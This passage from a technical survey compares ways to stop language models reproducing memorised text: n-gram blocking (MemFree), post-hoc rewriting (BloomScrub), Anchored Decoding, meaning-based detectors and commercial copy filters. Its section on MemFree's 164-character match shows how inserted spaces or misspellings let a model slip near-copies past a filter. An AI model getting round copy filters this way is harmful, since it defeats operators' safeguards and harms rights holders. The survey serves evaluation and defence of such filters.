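Ippolito and colleagues nevertheless report that MemFree has no observable effect on the model's usefulness, but their evidence is indirect. They checked the benchmarks' reference answers but give no benchmark scores for a model run with and without the filter. They also show that answers that didn't resemble the training passage without the filter still didn't with it. But that comparison measures only similarity to the training passage, so it cannot show whether the writing got worse.

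Vijayavallabh provides more direct evidence. A filter using a list of 10-grams from protected books blocked nothing in the answers to 850 ordinary prompts. The answers were therefore the same as without the filter, and no judge had to compare their quality. When a model had been trained to memorise the works on the list, the filter still reduced the share of text it reproduced from 42% to 2%.

Vijayavallabh had expected the cost to grow with the number of protected works, but the results did not bear this out:

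| Passages on the list | Ordinary tokens blocked, n = 10 | Ordinary tokens blocked, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 758 | 0.000% | 0.000% |
| 4,935 | 0.140% | 0.147% |
| 9,870 | 0.140% | 0.147% |

The largest list held 2.24 million n-grams, far fewer than a list for the whole Pile would hold. A block rate of 0.14% is about one token in 700. At that rate, a 200-token answer would have roughly a one in four chance of containing a block, and 850 such answers would contain about 240 blocks. The result of zero therefore probably comes from the smallest list.

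He and colleagues, by contrast, found that MemFree made answers much less accurate and fluent when it was strict enough to give strong protection. This is partly because strong protection favours short n-grams, and partly because the blocked n-grams for biography prompts came from matching Wikipedia passages. A good match would contain the names, dates and job titles that a correct biography needs.

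The three results are compatible because a list of long n-grams from novels rarely matches an answer about something else, while a list of short n-grams from an encyclopedia often matches an answer on the same subject. The damage may also not show up in average scores. If the filter changes two words in a 200-word summary, a score based on shared words barely drops, even if one of them was the name of the person the summary is about. Zhang and colleagues, who filtered news articles with n = 6, measured a small loss of two to three points in question answering.

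Vijayavallabh's result is the best guide for an operator who protects a limited set of novels. It is of little use for judging a filter that covers a whole training set. Such a filter would contain many more stock phrases and, at MemFree's published settings, would make about two false blocks in every 200 tokens.

### Reducing the cost

With a larger n, the filter no longer blocks most names and stock phrases, but it allows longer copies. If n were 20, the model could probably write the church's name in full, but it could also copy 19 tokens of a novel (about 14 words) before the filter acted. The filter would also miss more short secrets.

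Exempting individual names gives up much less protection than exempting a whole source. Suppose that a name has m tokens and the operator removes only the n-grams that lie entirely within it. Any longer copied run would include a neighbouring word and complete an n-gram that is still on the list. The longest possible copy is therefore the larger of:

n − 1 and m

For a 12-token name and n = 10, the limit rises from 9 tokens to 12. But the exemption doesn't always work. If the protected article says "members of" before the name, the filter will still block an answer that puts the same words before it. Somebody also has to decide which names to exempt. The operator should store the exemptions in an exact list, because a false positive in a Bloom filter of exemptions would let protected text through.

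Lowering the false-positive rate requires only more memory. Going from 1% to 0.01% doubles the size of the filter, so the 1.6 GB filter of repeated 10-grams would grow to about 3.2 GB. For a filter that small, there is little reason to accept two wrong blocks per answer. Names and phrases that really are on the list would still be blocked.

The software could also confirm each match in an exact index before blocking the token. At the 13 milliseconds per lookup reported for infini-gram, checking two false matches would add about 26 milliseconds to an answer. An exact index of a few thousand books would be far smaller than one of the whole Pile. Ippolito and colleagues point to research on Bloom filters that correct a false positive after it is found.

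## Rewriting the answer after it is finished

A rewriting system checks the model's answer after it is finished. If the answer contains a long quotation from protected text, a second model rewords the quotation using the whole answer as context, so no sentence has to continue from a forced word. BloomScrub, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is designed to work this way. It needs only the finished text, so even a customer who cannot see a model's logits could run it.

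### The BloomScrub loop

The operator first stores every 25-character sequence from the protected works in a Bloom filter, ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals. The operator also sets a threshold, written τ (the Greek letter tau), for how many characters of quotation are too many. Each answer then goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a complete answer.
2. Software looks up every 25-character window of the answer in the filter.
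3. It merges neighbouring hits into quotes.
4. If the longest quote is shorter than τ, the user receives the answer.
5. Otherwise, a rewriting model receives the answer with an instruction to reword the quote, and the software repeats the check on the new version.
6. If a long quote remains after a fixed number of rewrites, the software either returns the latest version or, with abstention switched on, refuses to answer.

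Zhang and colleagues allowed up to five rewrites and used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, as the rewriter. Their strictest threshold was 50 characters, or about eight words.

The instruction is to paraphrase the entire answer, keeping its meaning and tone, and to completely rewrite one specified part. The published algorithm passes along every quote it finds, but the prompt template includes only the longest. An answer with several long quotes may therefore need several rounds of rewriting, unless the general paraphrase also removes the others.

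### From matching windows to quotes

If k windows in a row are in the filter, each starting one character after the last, the software merges them into a single quote. With windows of n characters, its length is:

n + k − 1

For example, suppose n = 10 and the filter holds the two protected sentences used earlier, "The ferry leaves the north pier at noon." and "Meet me on the pier at midnight." The model writes "The ferry leaves the north pier at midnight." After normalisation this has 43 characters and therefore 34 windows, all of which are in the filter. The first 26 come from the ferry sentence and the last eight from the other. The table shows the windows where the source changes, with dots for spaces.

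| Window | Text | Protected sentence that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | th·pier·at | The ferry leaves… |
| 26 | h·pier·at· | The ferry leaves… |
| 27 | ·pier·at·m | Meet me on… |
| 28 | pier·at·mi | Meet me on… |

A Bloom filter does not record where a window came from, so the software merges the 34 hits into one 43-character quote that neither protected sentence contains. Zhang and colleagues call this a stitched quote. A filter with 43-character windows would not have flagged it.

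Merging works only if the fragments overlap by at least n − 1 characters, as they do here in the nine characters of " pier at ". With 25-character windows, the overlap must be at least 24. Merging also can't join text across a changed word, because replacing one letter in the middle of a passage alters all 25 windows that contain it. This leaves two shorter quotes with a gap between them.

The method tolerates false positives much better than MemFree does. One false hit produces a quote of only 25 characters, which is below the threshold. New text would be mistaken for a 50-character quote only if the filter gave 26 false hits in a row. A false hit next to a real quote can still make that quote appear slightly longer. Stock phrases are more likely to cause needless rewrites, since a large filter may contain enough of them to cover an ordinary sentence.

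### Changing the opening of a copied run

MemFree detects a listed 10-gram only after the model has written its first nine tokens. BloomScrub's rewriter starts again from the first word of the answer, so it can change the opening of the copied text, reorder the clauses or leave the sentence out. For example, it might change "The ferry leaves the north pier at noon" to "Passengers can board a midday boat at the north pier". A decoder that had already written "The ferry" could not produce that sentence.

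Openings matter because copying tends to start early in an answer, as He and colleagues found. Their method, Anchored Decoding, addresses this during generation. It compares how probable the prompt is under the main model and under the model trained on openly licensed text. If parts of the prompt are much more probable under the main model, the first tokens of the answer follow the openly trained model almost entirely. This makes a copied opening less likely, but the software still cannot revise a token after writing it.

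### What the certificate covers

Zhang and colleagues describe BloomScrub as certified. With abstention switched on, no answer will contain a verbatim quote (identical after normalisation) of τ or more characters from the indexed works. Works outside the filter have no protection. With abstention switched off, there is no certificate, because the software may return an answer that still contains a long quote.

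The certificate allows any number of shorter quotes. At τ = 50, a copied passage can pass with a small change in every 50 characters, or about every 12 tokens. MemFree with n = 10 forces a change at least every ten tokens, so its guarantee is slightly stricter on this point. BloomScrub's advantage comes from how much the rewriter changes, which the certificate does not cover.

The certificate holds because the filter never misses a stored sequence and the software refuses any answer that fails the check. It does not depend on the rewriter either. A system that refused at the first long quote, without rewriting anything, would have the same certificate but would refuse more often.

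The published algorithm is slightly stricter than necessary. After the last permitted rewrite, it decides whether to refuse based on the quotes found before that rewrite, so it refuses even if the rewrite succeeded. This discards some good answers but lets no long quote through.

### How often long quotes survive

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on news articles until it often repeated them. They used NewsSpan, a collection of 28,000 *New York Times* articles, and NewsQA, a collection of 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The model received the first 200 tokens of an article and continued it. Without rewriting, about 60% of answers contained a quote of more than 50 characters. The table shows how many still did after rewriting.

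| Version of BloomScrub | NewsSpan | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| General paraphrase, no quote named | 16.8% | 12.1% |
| Quote named, no abstention | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| Quote named, with abstention | 0.0% | 0.0% |

General paraphrasing thus removes most of the cases. Naming the quote removes about a third of the rest in NewsSpan and half in NewsQA, with almost no effect on the quality scores. Quotes longer than 100 characters survived in at most 0.1% of answers in any version.

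The zeros in the last row result from the rule that the software must refuse every answer that still has a long quote, so they don't measure the rewriter's skill. The software refused at least one in nine answers for NewsSpan and one in 18 for NewsQA. An operator should expect much lower refusal rates in ordinary use, because the researchers trained and prompted the model to copy. Average relevance, which another language model scored out of five, fell from 2.9 to 2.6 for NewsSpan and from 3.3 to 3.1 for NewsQA.

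Some of the surviving quotes are hard to reword because they contain long names. Without abstention, 27% of those in NewsSpan and 43% in NewsQA contained a name of at least 30 characters, compared with 12% and 10.5% of the long quotes in unprotected answers. But more than half of the surviving quotes contained no such name, so Zhang and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the rewriter had dealt with most of the quotes it could change. One quote without a long name was a question about whether healthy people should wear masks outdoors, which is easy to rephrase. Others, such as a list of three men and their ages, are hard to reword even though each name is short.

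Zhang and colleagues present the rewriter's freedom to keep a long name as an advantage over MemFree, but this advantage disappears when abstention is on. The name of the Fundamentalist Church in the earlier example has 62 characters, so at τ = 50 the software would refuse any answer that spelled it out. An operator has to choose between allowing exceptions for such names and keeping the certificate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could vary the threshold with the context.

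### Errors that the rewriter adds

A rewriter can change facts as well as wording, and BloomScrub checks only for quotes. The paper's example of two rounds of rewriting is a passage about Al-Majeed, an Iraqi official executed for genocide. The model's draft began mid-sentence with "chemical nickname", and after two rewrites the text called him an "infamous chemical engineer". The draft also said that the execution had been delayed "for political rather than legal reasons". The first rewrite broke off before giving a reason, and the second gave an invented one, citing the complexity of the trials and the need for thorough investigations.

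In the second round, the software flagged 68 characters from a sentence about a gas attack that killed around 5,000 people. The rewriter removed the quote by deleting the whole sentence. It also opened its answer with "Here's a paraphrased version of the text", which a user would have seen.

Errors can build up because each round starts from the previous version instead of the original draft. In the tests, scores for avoiding invented details fell from 2.3 to 2.1 out of five on NewsSpan and from 2.9 to 2.5 on NewsQA. New errors may not explain the whole decline, because the judge compared each answer with the real article, which gave an advantage to answers that copied it. A stronger rewriter would probably make fewer mistakes, and the software could prompt it to check the final version against the first draft.

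### Close paraphrase and detectors of meaning

Because the instruction is to preserve meaning, the rewrite keeps an article's facts, often in the same order, and would likewise keep a novel's scenes. The filter does not detect this kind of close paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues say that removing verbatim quotes is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding copyright risk.

Some newer systems use a trained detector that judges meaning, so that a model withholds particular facts however they are worded. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes one called CURE. The model writes a draft, and a keyword search uses the question and the draft to find the most relevant entries in a list of forbidden facts. A small add-on to the same model then judges whether the draft reveals any of them and, if so, rewrites it.

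Kim and colleagues tested CURE on facts about invented authors. Some questions were indirect, such as one that asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" without naming the author. On these questions, CURE reduced leaks by 69%, compared with 7% and 11% for two methods that do not check the finished answer.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A small classifier checks each sentence of the working. When it finds a sentence that reveals a forbidden fact, the software deletes that sentence and everything after it. The software then inserts a learned vector into the model's input, where a word would normally go, which steers the model towards saying that it does not know. The model continues from there, and the software repeats the process if the classifier finds another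 leak.

In tests of REDaCT on invented authors, no final answer revealed a forbidden fact, although some of the model's reasoning still contained traces. Every answer became a refusal, so REDaCT is closer to abstention than to rewriting. Unlike BloomScrub, it also needs access to the model's internal inputs. Maccoby and Wang note that leaks spread over several sentences may be harder to locate.

Neither system can provide BloomScrub's certificate, because a trained detector sometimes misses a leak. An operator who needs to catch both exact quotes and paraphrases could run both kinds of check in sequence.

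### A rewriter that has memorised the passage

In BloomScrub's tests, the researchers trained the writing model, but not the rewriter, on the news articles. An operator who uses one model for both jobs would be asking it to reword a passage it has memorised. Switching to another general-purpose model may not help, because that model may have been trained on the same books. For example, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B produced a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that matched the book by 99.2%. BloomScrub's rewriter belongs to the same model family, but it is smaller, and smaller models usually memorise less.

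Such a rewriter might restore the original wording or add another memorised passage. If the filter includes the source work, the next check finds the copied text and triggers another rewrite or a refusal. Otherwise, the text reaches the user. Repeated attempts may also achieve little because Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding. A rewriter that returned an answer unchanged would receive the same instruction in the next round and return the same answer again. Sampling, or using a different model for later rounds, would avoid this.

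CURE's results show that an untrained corrector can be weak. On a test of hazardous knowledge, the unprotected model chose the right answer 49% of the time, and asking it to correct itself reduced this only to 32%. Training it to recognise and revise leaks reduced the rate to 2.4%. Kim and colleagues found that the original answers were still too probable after this training, so they added a second stage that taught the model to prefer the revised version, which lowered the rate to 1.3%. Withholding a fact differs from rewording a sentence, but an operator could train a rewriter for BloomScrub in a similar way.

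### Delay and streaming

Every rewrite produces a complete new answer. If the rewriter is as fast as the original model and the answer's length stays the same, r rewrites multiply the generation time by:

1 + r

At 50 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes four seconds without rewriting, eight with one rewrite and 24 with five. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average rose to about two rewrites per answer at the strictest thresholds, which would mean a 12-second wait, though ordinary answers would rarely need rewriting.

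Checking with MemFree's filter takes little time by comparison. An answer of 200 tokens has about 800 characters and therefore about 776 windows, and at the filter's reported speed, looking them all up takes about four milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an exact index could replace the filter, but it could be much slower for a large collection. At the 4.5 seconds per answer reported in *OLMoTrace*, an initial check and five more after rewrites would take 27 seconds.

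Measured delays are available for the two systems that detect meaning:

| System | Test | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Questions about invented authors | 32% |
| REDaCT | Questions that all triggered a regeneration | 5.9% |
| REDaCT | Questions that triggered none | 0.8% |

CURE is a better guide than REDaCT to BloomScrub's running time because CURE and BloomScrub both write a full replacement. Kim and colleagues estimate that CURE's running time could double if every answer needed correcting. REDaCT is faster because it keeps the working before the leak and replaces the rest with a short refusal.

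These figures leave out a delay for every user of a product that normally displays answers as the model writes them. BloomScrub cannot show anything until it has checked the complete answer, because a rewrite may change the first sentence. In the example above, the user waits four seconds even when the answer needs no correction. The delay matters little for a report prepared in the background but a great deal in a conversation.

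An operator could shorten the wait by checking and releasing one paragraph at a time. To keep the certificate, the software would have to include the last τ − 1 characters of the released text in each check, in case a quote ran across the break. If one did, the rewriter could change only the part that the user had not yet seen.

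## Blocking and rewriting on the same tests

Zhang and colleagues, who designed BloomScrub, ran the main direct comparison between it and MemFree. They used the test described earlier, in which a small Llama model trained on news articles continued articles from NewsSpan and NewsQA. MemFree used n = 6. BloomScrub rewrote answers that contained quotes of 50 characters or more, and abstention was turned off.

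### The direct comparison

| Articles | Defence | Longest match (characters) | Question answering (F1) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsSpan | None | 542 | 47.9% | 27.2% |
| NewsSpan | MemFree | 73 | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| NewsSpan | BloomScrub | 54 | 47.8% | 55.7% |
| NewsQA | None | 314 | 27.7% | 26.7% |
| NewsQA | MemFree | 164 | 25.8% | 41.5% |
| NewsQA | BloomScrub | 50 | 27.7% | 52.7% |

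The longest match is the longest run of text that any answer shares with the true continuation, so a single bad answer determines it. The F1 score measures how many words the model's answers to factual questions share with the correct ones. The win rate is the chance that a method's answer is less similar to the article than another method's, for a randomly chosen prompt, competing method and measure of similarity. It depends on which methods a study includes, so win rates from different studies are not comparable.

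BloomScrub left shorter matches than MemFree on both collections, and the difference is clearer in how often quotes remained. With MemFree, 33.4% of NewsSpan answers and 24.1% of NewsQA answers contained a quote of more than 50 characters, about three to four times as many as with BloomScrub. Both methods removed most quotes of more than 100 characters, which appeared in 20.0% of NewsSpan answers and 22.7% of NewsQA answers without a defence. MemFree reduced these shares to 0.7% and 2.9%, and BloomScrub reduced them to almost zero.

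The F1 scores are only weak evidence that rewriting preserves accuracy, because the correct answers for NewsSpan are at most three words long. A reply that short contains no 50-character quote, so the rewriter has nothing to change. MemFree can act on much shorter runs of text, which explains why it lost two to three points.

The quality ratings are a better test because they cover the long continuations that BloomScrub did rewrite. Another language model scored each answer out of five, and a higher score is better in every row.

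| Rating | NewsSpan, MemFree | NewsSpan, BloomScrub | NewsQA, MemFree | NewsQA, BloomScrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Agreement with the article | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Freedom from invented details | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

On NewsQA, MemFree scored slightly higher than BloomScrub on all three ratings. On NewsSpan, BloomScrub scored a tenth of a point higher on two of them. The judge gives higher ratings to answers that stay close to the real article, as MemFree's do. The ratings therefore give no good reason to prefer either method.

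A prompt from a report on a vaccine, which stops mid-sentence at "The trials included more than", shows how both methods can damage an answer. MemFree's answer completes the sentence but later gives the period for the three doses as six weeks instead of six months. The same model gave the correct period when it had only a system prompt. BloomScrub's answer leaves the sentence unfinished and starts a new one, probably because the rewriter receives the answer without the prompt. The answer also includes a muddled statistic in which 70% of vaccinated men have fewer warts, "resulting in an 89% decrease".

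### How 164 characters survived the block

With n = 6, MemFree should prevent the model from copying more than five listed tokens in a row. Yet its longest match on NewsQA was 164 characters, and its longest match in words was 30. The discrepancy comes from how the researchers measured matches.

The measure that Zhang and colleagues call the longest common subsequence is almost certainly the longest common substring, which, unlike a subsequence, can't have gaps. They took it from CoTaEval, a benchmark that *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* introduced in 2024. He and colleagues, who follow CoTaEval's implementation, define the measure as an unbroken run. The results for BloomScrub on NewsSpan also suggest a substring. The longest match in any answer was 11 words, but on another CoTaEval measure, which adds up all the matching runs of more than three words in an answer,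 one answer reached 63 words. A subsequence could have joined many of those runs into a much longer match.

Before comparing two texts, CoTaEval converts them to lower case and removes punctuation and spaces, whereas MemFree compares exact tokens. A change in spacing alone therefore gets past MemFree's block but does not affect CoTaEval's comparison.

For example, suppose n = 3 and the model has memorised "The ferry leaves the north pier at noon." Each time the filter rejects a token, the model writes an extra space and then the token it wanted:

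The ferry␣ leaves the␣ north pier␣ at noon␣ .

Here ␣ marks an extra space that is its own token. The answer contains no listed 3-gram, but it matches the original for all 32 letters once the software removes spaces and punctuation.

With n = 6, a 30-word run needs at least five such changes. CoTaEval reports that models under MemFree often make these changes by adding spaces and line breaks or misspelling words. Even without blocking, a model that writes commas normally departs from the listed tokens, because CoTaEval's copies of the news articles have a space before each comma.

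The filter may also have contributed. CoTaEval uses the Bloom filter design of Marone and Van Durme, which stores non-overlapping blocks of text instead of a block starting at every position. If Zhang and colleagues did the same for MemFree, the filter could miss runs of up to ten tokens. Such runs are still far shorter than 30 words, so changes that the measure ignores remain the most likely explanation.

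Such changes must have been common, since a quarter to a third of MemFree's answers contained a quote of more than 50 characters, which is usually well over five tokens. Six tokens are about 24 characters, almost the same as BloomScrub's 25-character windows, but only BloomScrub ignored spacing, punctuation and capitals. Part of BloomScrub's advantage may therefore come from better text matching, which a blocking method could also use.

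### System prompts and reversed context-aware decoding

Zhang and colleagues tested two other defences. One was a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message. They used the prompt from DBRX, an open model released in 2024, which included an instruction not to provide news articles, lyrics or poems. It had almost no effect on long quotes. On NewsSpan, 63.7% of answers contained a quote of more than 50 characters with the prompt, compared with 62.5% without it. On NewsQA, the longest match was 575 characters with the prompt and 314 without it.

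Reversed context-aware decoding (R-CAD) searches the protected works for the passage closest to the user's prompt. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with that passage in its input and once without. The software then lowers the scores of tokens that the passage makes more likely:

new score = (1 + α) × score without the passage − α × score with the passage

The operator sets α, the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 1, "noon" scores 3 without the passage and 6 with it, and "dawn" scores 2 without it and 1 with it. The new scores are 0 for "noon" and 3 for "dawn", so greedy decoding chooses "dawn".

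R-CAD had the highest win rate on NewsQA, 65.3%, and came within a point of BloomScrub on NewsSpan. But it left matches of up to 291 characters, possibly because the search sometimes missed the right article. On both collections, it also had the lowest ratings for relevance and for invented details. Some of its answers contained run-together words such as "windsstrengthened".

R-CAD can suppress facts along with wording. In CoTaEval's test, the model scored 40.5 on questions about protected articles when R-CAD's search did not find a close enough passage. When the researchers made sure the search found the article, the score fell to 14.9 with α = 1 and to 5.7 with α = 3. R-CAD also roughly halves the model's speed, because the model runs twice for each token.

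### CoTaEval

CoTaEval tested MemFree earlier. One of its eight authors had helped design MemFree, but none worked on BloomScrub. The researchers tested several chat models, now old, in two situations. In the first, the protected text was in the model's prompt, as when a search tool fetches an article. In the second, they had trained the model on the articles. The table gives win rates for news.

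| Where the model got the article | Model | No defence | System prompt | MemFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | 25.4% | 59.1% | 45.7% |
| Prompt | Llama 2 70B | 15.9% | 28.4% | 62.8% |
| Prompt | Gemma 2 9B | 16.4% | 18.7% | 71.8% |
| Training | Llama 2 7B | 19.6% | 54.1% | 24.8% |

The last row included more rival methods, so only comparisons within a row are fair. MemFree helped considerably when the article was in the prompt but barely helped when the model had memorised it. A model trained on the articles may return to the text more readily after each forced change.

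System prompts did better here than in Zhang and colleagues' test, at least with the smaller Llama model. They work only when they make the model refuse in its first few words. In one example, the prompt made the model refuse, and it copied no text. In another, the model gave the same answer with and without the prompt, including a copied run of 154 words.

Varying n shows how protection trades off against usefulness. These results are for Llama 2 7B with the news article in its prompt.

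| Setting | Win rate | F1, protected articles | F1, other articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.2% | 53.9 | 55.8 | 1.00 |
| n = 24 | 43.0% | 53.9 | 55.8 | 0.95 |
| n = 12 | 48.4% | 53.5 | 55.8 | 0.93 |
| n = 6 | 63.0% | 47.3 | 53.9 | 0.92 |

MemFree at n = 12 doubled the win rate compared with no defence and barely lowered question-answering scores. Reducing n from 12 to 6 raised the win rate further but lowered scores on questions about the protected articles by about six points. Most of the loss at n = 6 was therefore in answering questions about facts from those articles, which anyone is free to repeat. At every setting, MemFree did little to reduce near copies or similarity of meaning.

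Numbers were especially affected. In a weather report, "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" became "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season". In an arithmetic exercise unrelated to the news, $12,000 became "$12,00", yet the AI judge lowered the answer's score only from 10 to 9.

The likely cause is that Llama 2 makes each digit a separate token. "12,000" is then six tokens, so if any listed article contains the number, the filter blocks its final zero wherever the model tries to write it. Llama 3.1 groups up to three digits in a token, so the number takes only three tokens and would not trigger the block by itself at n = 6. A value of n that works with one tokeniser can therefore damage numbers with another.

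### Anchored Decoding

Anchored Decoding, the method of He and colleagues, needs no list. It combines the main model with the openly trained one, here called the safe model. At each step it multiplies their probabilities, with a weight w between 0 and 1, and rescales the results to add up to one:

new probability ∝ (safe model's probability)^w × (main model's probability)^(1 − w)

Suppose the main model gives "noon" 0.9 and "dawn" 0.1, and the safe model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With w = 0.5, each gets a probability of 0.5. The software chooses the smallest w that keeps the distance from the safe model within a budget. It measures this distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the safe model's. In the example, the distance is about 0.51. Each token adds k units to the budget, and the software can save unused units for later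 tokens. If the main model seems to have memorised the prompt, the budget starts below zero.

The guarantee limits the expected total distance from the safe model over a whole answer, but it does not rule out any particular copy. If the safe model gives a memorised token a probability of 5%, copying that token uses about three units of the allowed distance. With k = 1 and no initial debt, 100 tokens on which the models agree would leave 100 units unused. The next 50 tokens would add 50 more, and the total of 150 would be enough to copy a 50-token passage exactly at three units per token. A smaller k gives a stricter limit but keeps the answer closer to the weaker model.

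He and colleagues compared this method with MemFree on passages from 16 copyrighted novels and on requests for biographies. They tried n = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. For each setting, they plotted usefulness against the share of the copying gap it closed, where 0% is the main model's level of copying and 100% is the safe model's. Most of MemFree's settings fell well below the study's 75% target. The table shows the best results above that target for Llama 3.1 70B, paired with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters.

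| Method | Factual claims supported by sources | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| MemFree | 37% | 3.18 |
| R-CAD | 37% | 3.38 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.02 |
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 |

TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" and "from" from a smaller model and the rest from the main one. Like Anchored Decoding, it needs no list of protected text. Both methods gave more accurate and more fluent answers than MemFree at this level of protection.

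MemFree reached the target in only one of six model pairs, but the six results are not independent. MemFree uses only the main model, and the six pairs share three main models. One of these, Llama 3.1 70B, ran in both a token version and a byte version, so there were four distinct MemFree systems. The token version of Llama 3.1 70B reached the target. The byte version did not, but it was paired with a different safe model and so had a different target.

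The test also put MemFree at a disadvantage, because its list depended on a search finding the right passage. The comparison with system prompts was also unfair, because the main models had not been trained to follow instructions.

### How much the comparison proves

CoTaEval and the test by He and colleagues both support the criticism that MemFree leaves near copies, but neither includes BloomScrub. The evidence that rewriting does better comes from BloomScrub's designers, and several of their choices favoured their method.

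BloomScrub rewrites any answer with a quote of 50 characters or more, and one of the main measures counts answers with quotes of more than 50 characters. The rewriting loop therefore directly targets that measure, while MemFree uses a different rule. Zhang and colleagues also ran MemFree only at n = 6, following CoTaEval, which had picked that value from only three.

BloomScrub could also use more computing time than MemFree, because it could write up to five more answers after its first, while MemFree wrote only one. With the same computing time, an operator could have MemFree generate six answers by sampling and return the one that needed the fewest blocks, which would probably be the least like the article.

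The model was also small, and the researchers had trained it to repeat the articles, which makes the test demanding. However, a large model that memorised a novel during normal training may respond differently to a forced change.

Rewriting probably removes more near copies than blocking, because it can change whole sentences. The increase in Levenshtein distance described earlier is consistent with this. How many more it removes is much less certain. A fairer test would give both methods the same normalised list and the same computing time, and use a model that had memorised its text in ordinary training.

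### Choosing between them

| | MemFree | BloomScrub | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's scores at every step | Only the finished answer | The scores of two models |
| Guarantee | The model completes no listed n-gram | With abstention, no quote of τ or more characters | A limit on the expected distance from the safe model |
| Coverage | Exact token sequences from listed works | Quotes from listed works, whatever their spacing, punctuation or capitals | Text that the safe model has not learned |
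| Usefulness | Small n damages names, numbers and facts | Short answers stay the same; long rewrites can add errors | Best of the methods in its designers' test |
| Delay | 0% to 8% slower | One more full answer for each rewrite | About 1.1 times slower |
| Streaming | Yes | Only after checking an answer or paragraph | Yes |

An operator who must display text immediately can use MemFree or Anchored Decoding. A customer who receives only finished text can use BloomScrub. An operator with full access could combine blocking and rewriting, but running one after the other may work badly.

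Blocking can hide copies from the rewriter. With n = 10, MemFree changes at least one token in every ten of a copied passage. If it misspells or substitutes words, the unchanged runs between them are about nine tokens long, or 36 characters. BloomScrub with τ = 50 would find no long quote and would return the near copy without rewriting it. Extra spaces would not hide the copy, because BloomScrub ignores them.

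A better arrangement would use the blocklist only to detect copying. The software would look up each new n-gram but let the model continue even when it finds a match. A copied passage would produce a match at every token after the first nine, while most stock phrases would produce only one or two. After five matches in a row, which indicate a copied run of 14 tokens, the software would stop displaying the answer. A rewriter would then reword the part the user hasn't seen, and the software would check the new wording before displaying it.

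To keep the whole run off the screen, the software would have to hold back the latest 14 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, this would delay the display by about 0.3 seconds. Ordinary answers would otherwise appear normally, with no forced words, and only those that set off the alarm would wait for a rewrite. The alarm should compare normalised text, or it would miss the same altered copies that MemFree misses.

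Blocking would still be useful in two places. An operator could apply it to the rewriter, so that a rewriter that has memorised the passage would find it harder to restore the original wording. It could also protect short secrets, using the separate list described earlier. A phone number is far shorter than 50 characters, so it would never trigger a rewrite in BloomScrub.

Anchored Decoding could replace blocking in the first stage. It makes copying less likely without forcing a change every few tokens, so the copies that remain should be easier for a quote detector to find. He et al. consider their method compatible with rewriting but leave combining the two to future work.

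## Filters in products and what is known of them

Several companies run copying filters in their products, but they have published much less about them than the MemFree and BloomScrub researchers published about theirs. GitHub, Google and Microsoft describe their filters in customer documentation. OpenAI described its filter in a court brief in September 2026, after authors and news publishers sued it. The table is based on these descriptions and uses the GitHub, Google and Microsoft documentation as it stood in 2025.

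| Filter | What it looks for | When it acts | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | About 150 characters that match public code on GitHub | Before a suggestion appears | No suggestion, or a suggestion with links to the matching code |
| Google's Gemini API | Text that resembles existing material, length not stated | During generation | An answer that stops, with the code RECITATION |
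| Microsoft's detector | Known lyrics, articles, recipes, some web pages and public code | After generation, or while the text streams | A warning or a blocked answer, as the operator chooses |
| OpenAI's filter | Training text that its models tend to repeat | As the model generates the answer | Not disclosed |

All four descriptions come from the companies themselves. No published test seems to compare any of these products with its filter on and off.

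### GitHub Copilot

Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. A user, or the company that pays for the account, can block suggestions that match public code. GitHub's documentation still gives the match length described earlier, about 150 characters. It also mentions near matches but does not define them, so a customer cannot tell whether the filter would catch code with renamed variables, which got past it in the 2022 tests.

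A run of 150 characters is three times BloomScrub's strictest threshold and fills about four short lines of code, so the filter does not catch many short functions. This gap matters less in code than it would in prose, because programmers often write the same short function independently.

Customers can also allow matches. Copilot then lists the public projects that contain the code, along with their licences. Listing the sources suits program code, since many licences permit copying as long as the programmer gives credit.

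GitHub reports that fewer than 1% of suggestions match public code. The true share of copied code could be higher, because the filter searches only an index of public code on GitHub. GitHub refreshes that index every few months, so it also lacks the newest code.

### Google's recitation stop

Google's Gemini API returns a code with each answer that gives the reason the answer ended. The code RECITATION means that Google's software stopped the answer because the text may resemble existing data. Google does not publish how long a match must be or which collection it searches.

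Google advises developers who receive this code to make the prompt more distinctive and to raise the temperature, which makes sampling more random. At a temperature of 2, the highest the API allows, the software in effect takes the square root of each token's probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

For example, suppose the model gives each correct token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative the remaining 0.001. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of an exact 50-token copy from about 95% to 21%. But if the model returns to the passage after each change, its output still differs from the original in only one or two tokens on average. A developer who raises the temperature as advised may therefore get a near copy. Whether Google's filter would stop it depends on the undisclosed match length.

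Some recognised passages still reach the user. The API can attach citations that give each passage's start and end points, web address and licence. Google describes the cited passages as recited from copyrighted material in the model's training data. Google does not explain why some recited passages are cited while others cause the answer to stop.

### Microsoft's protected-material detection

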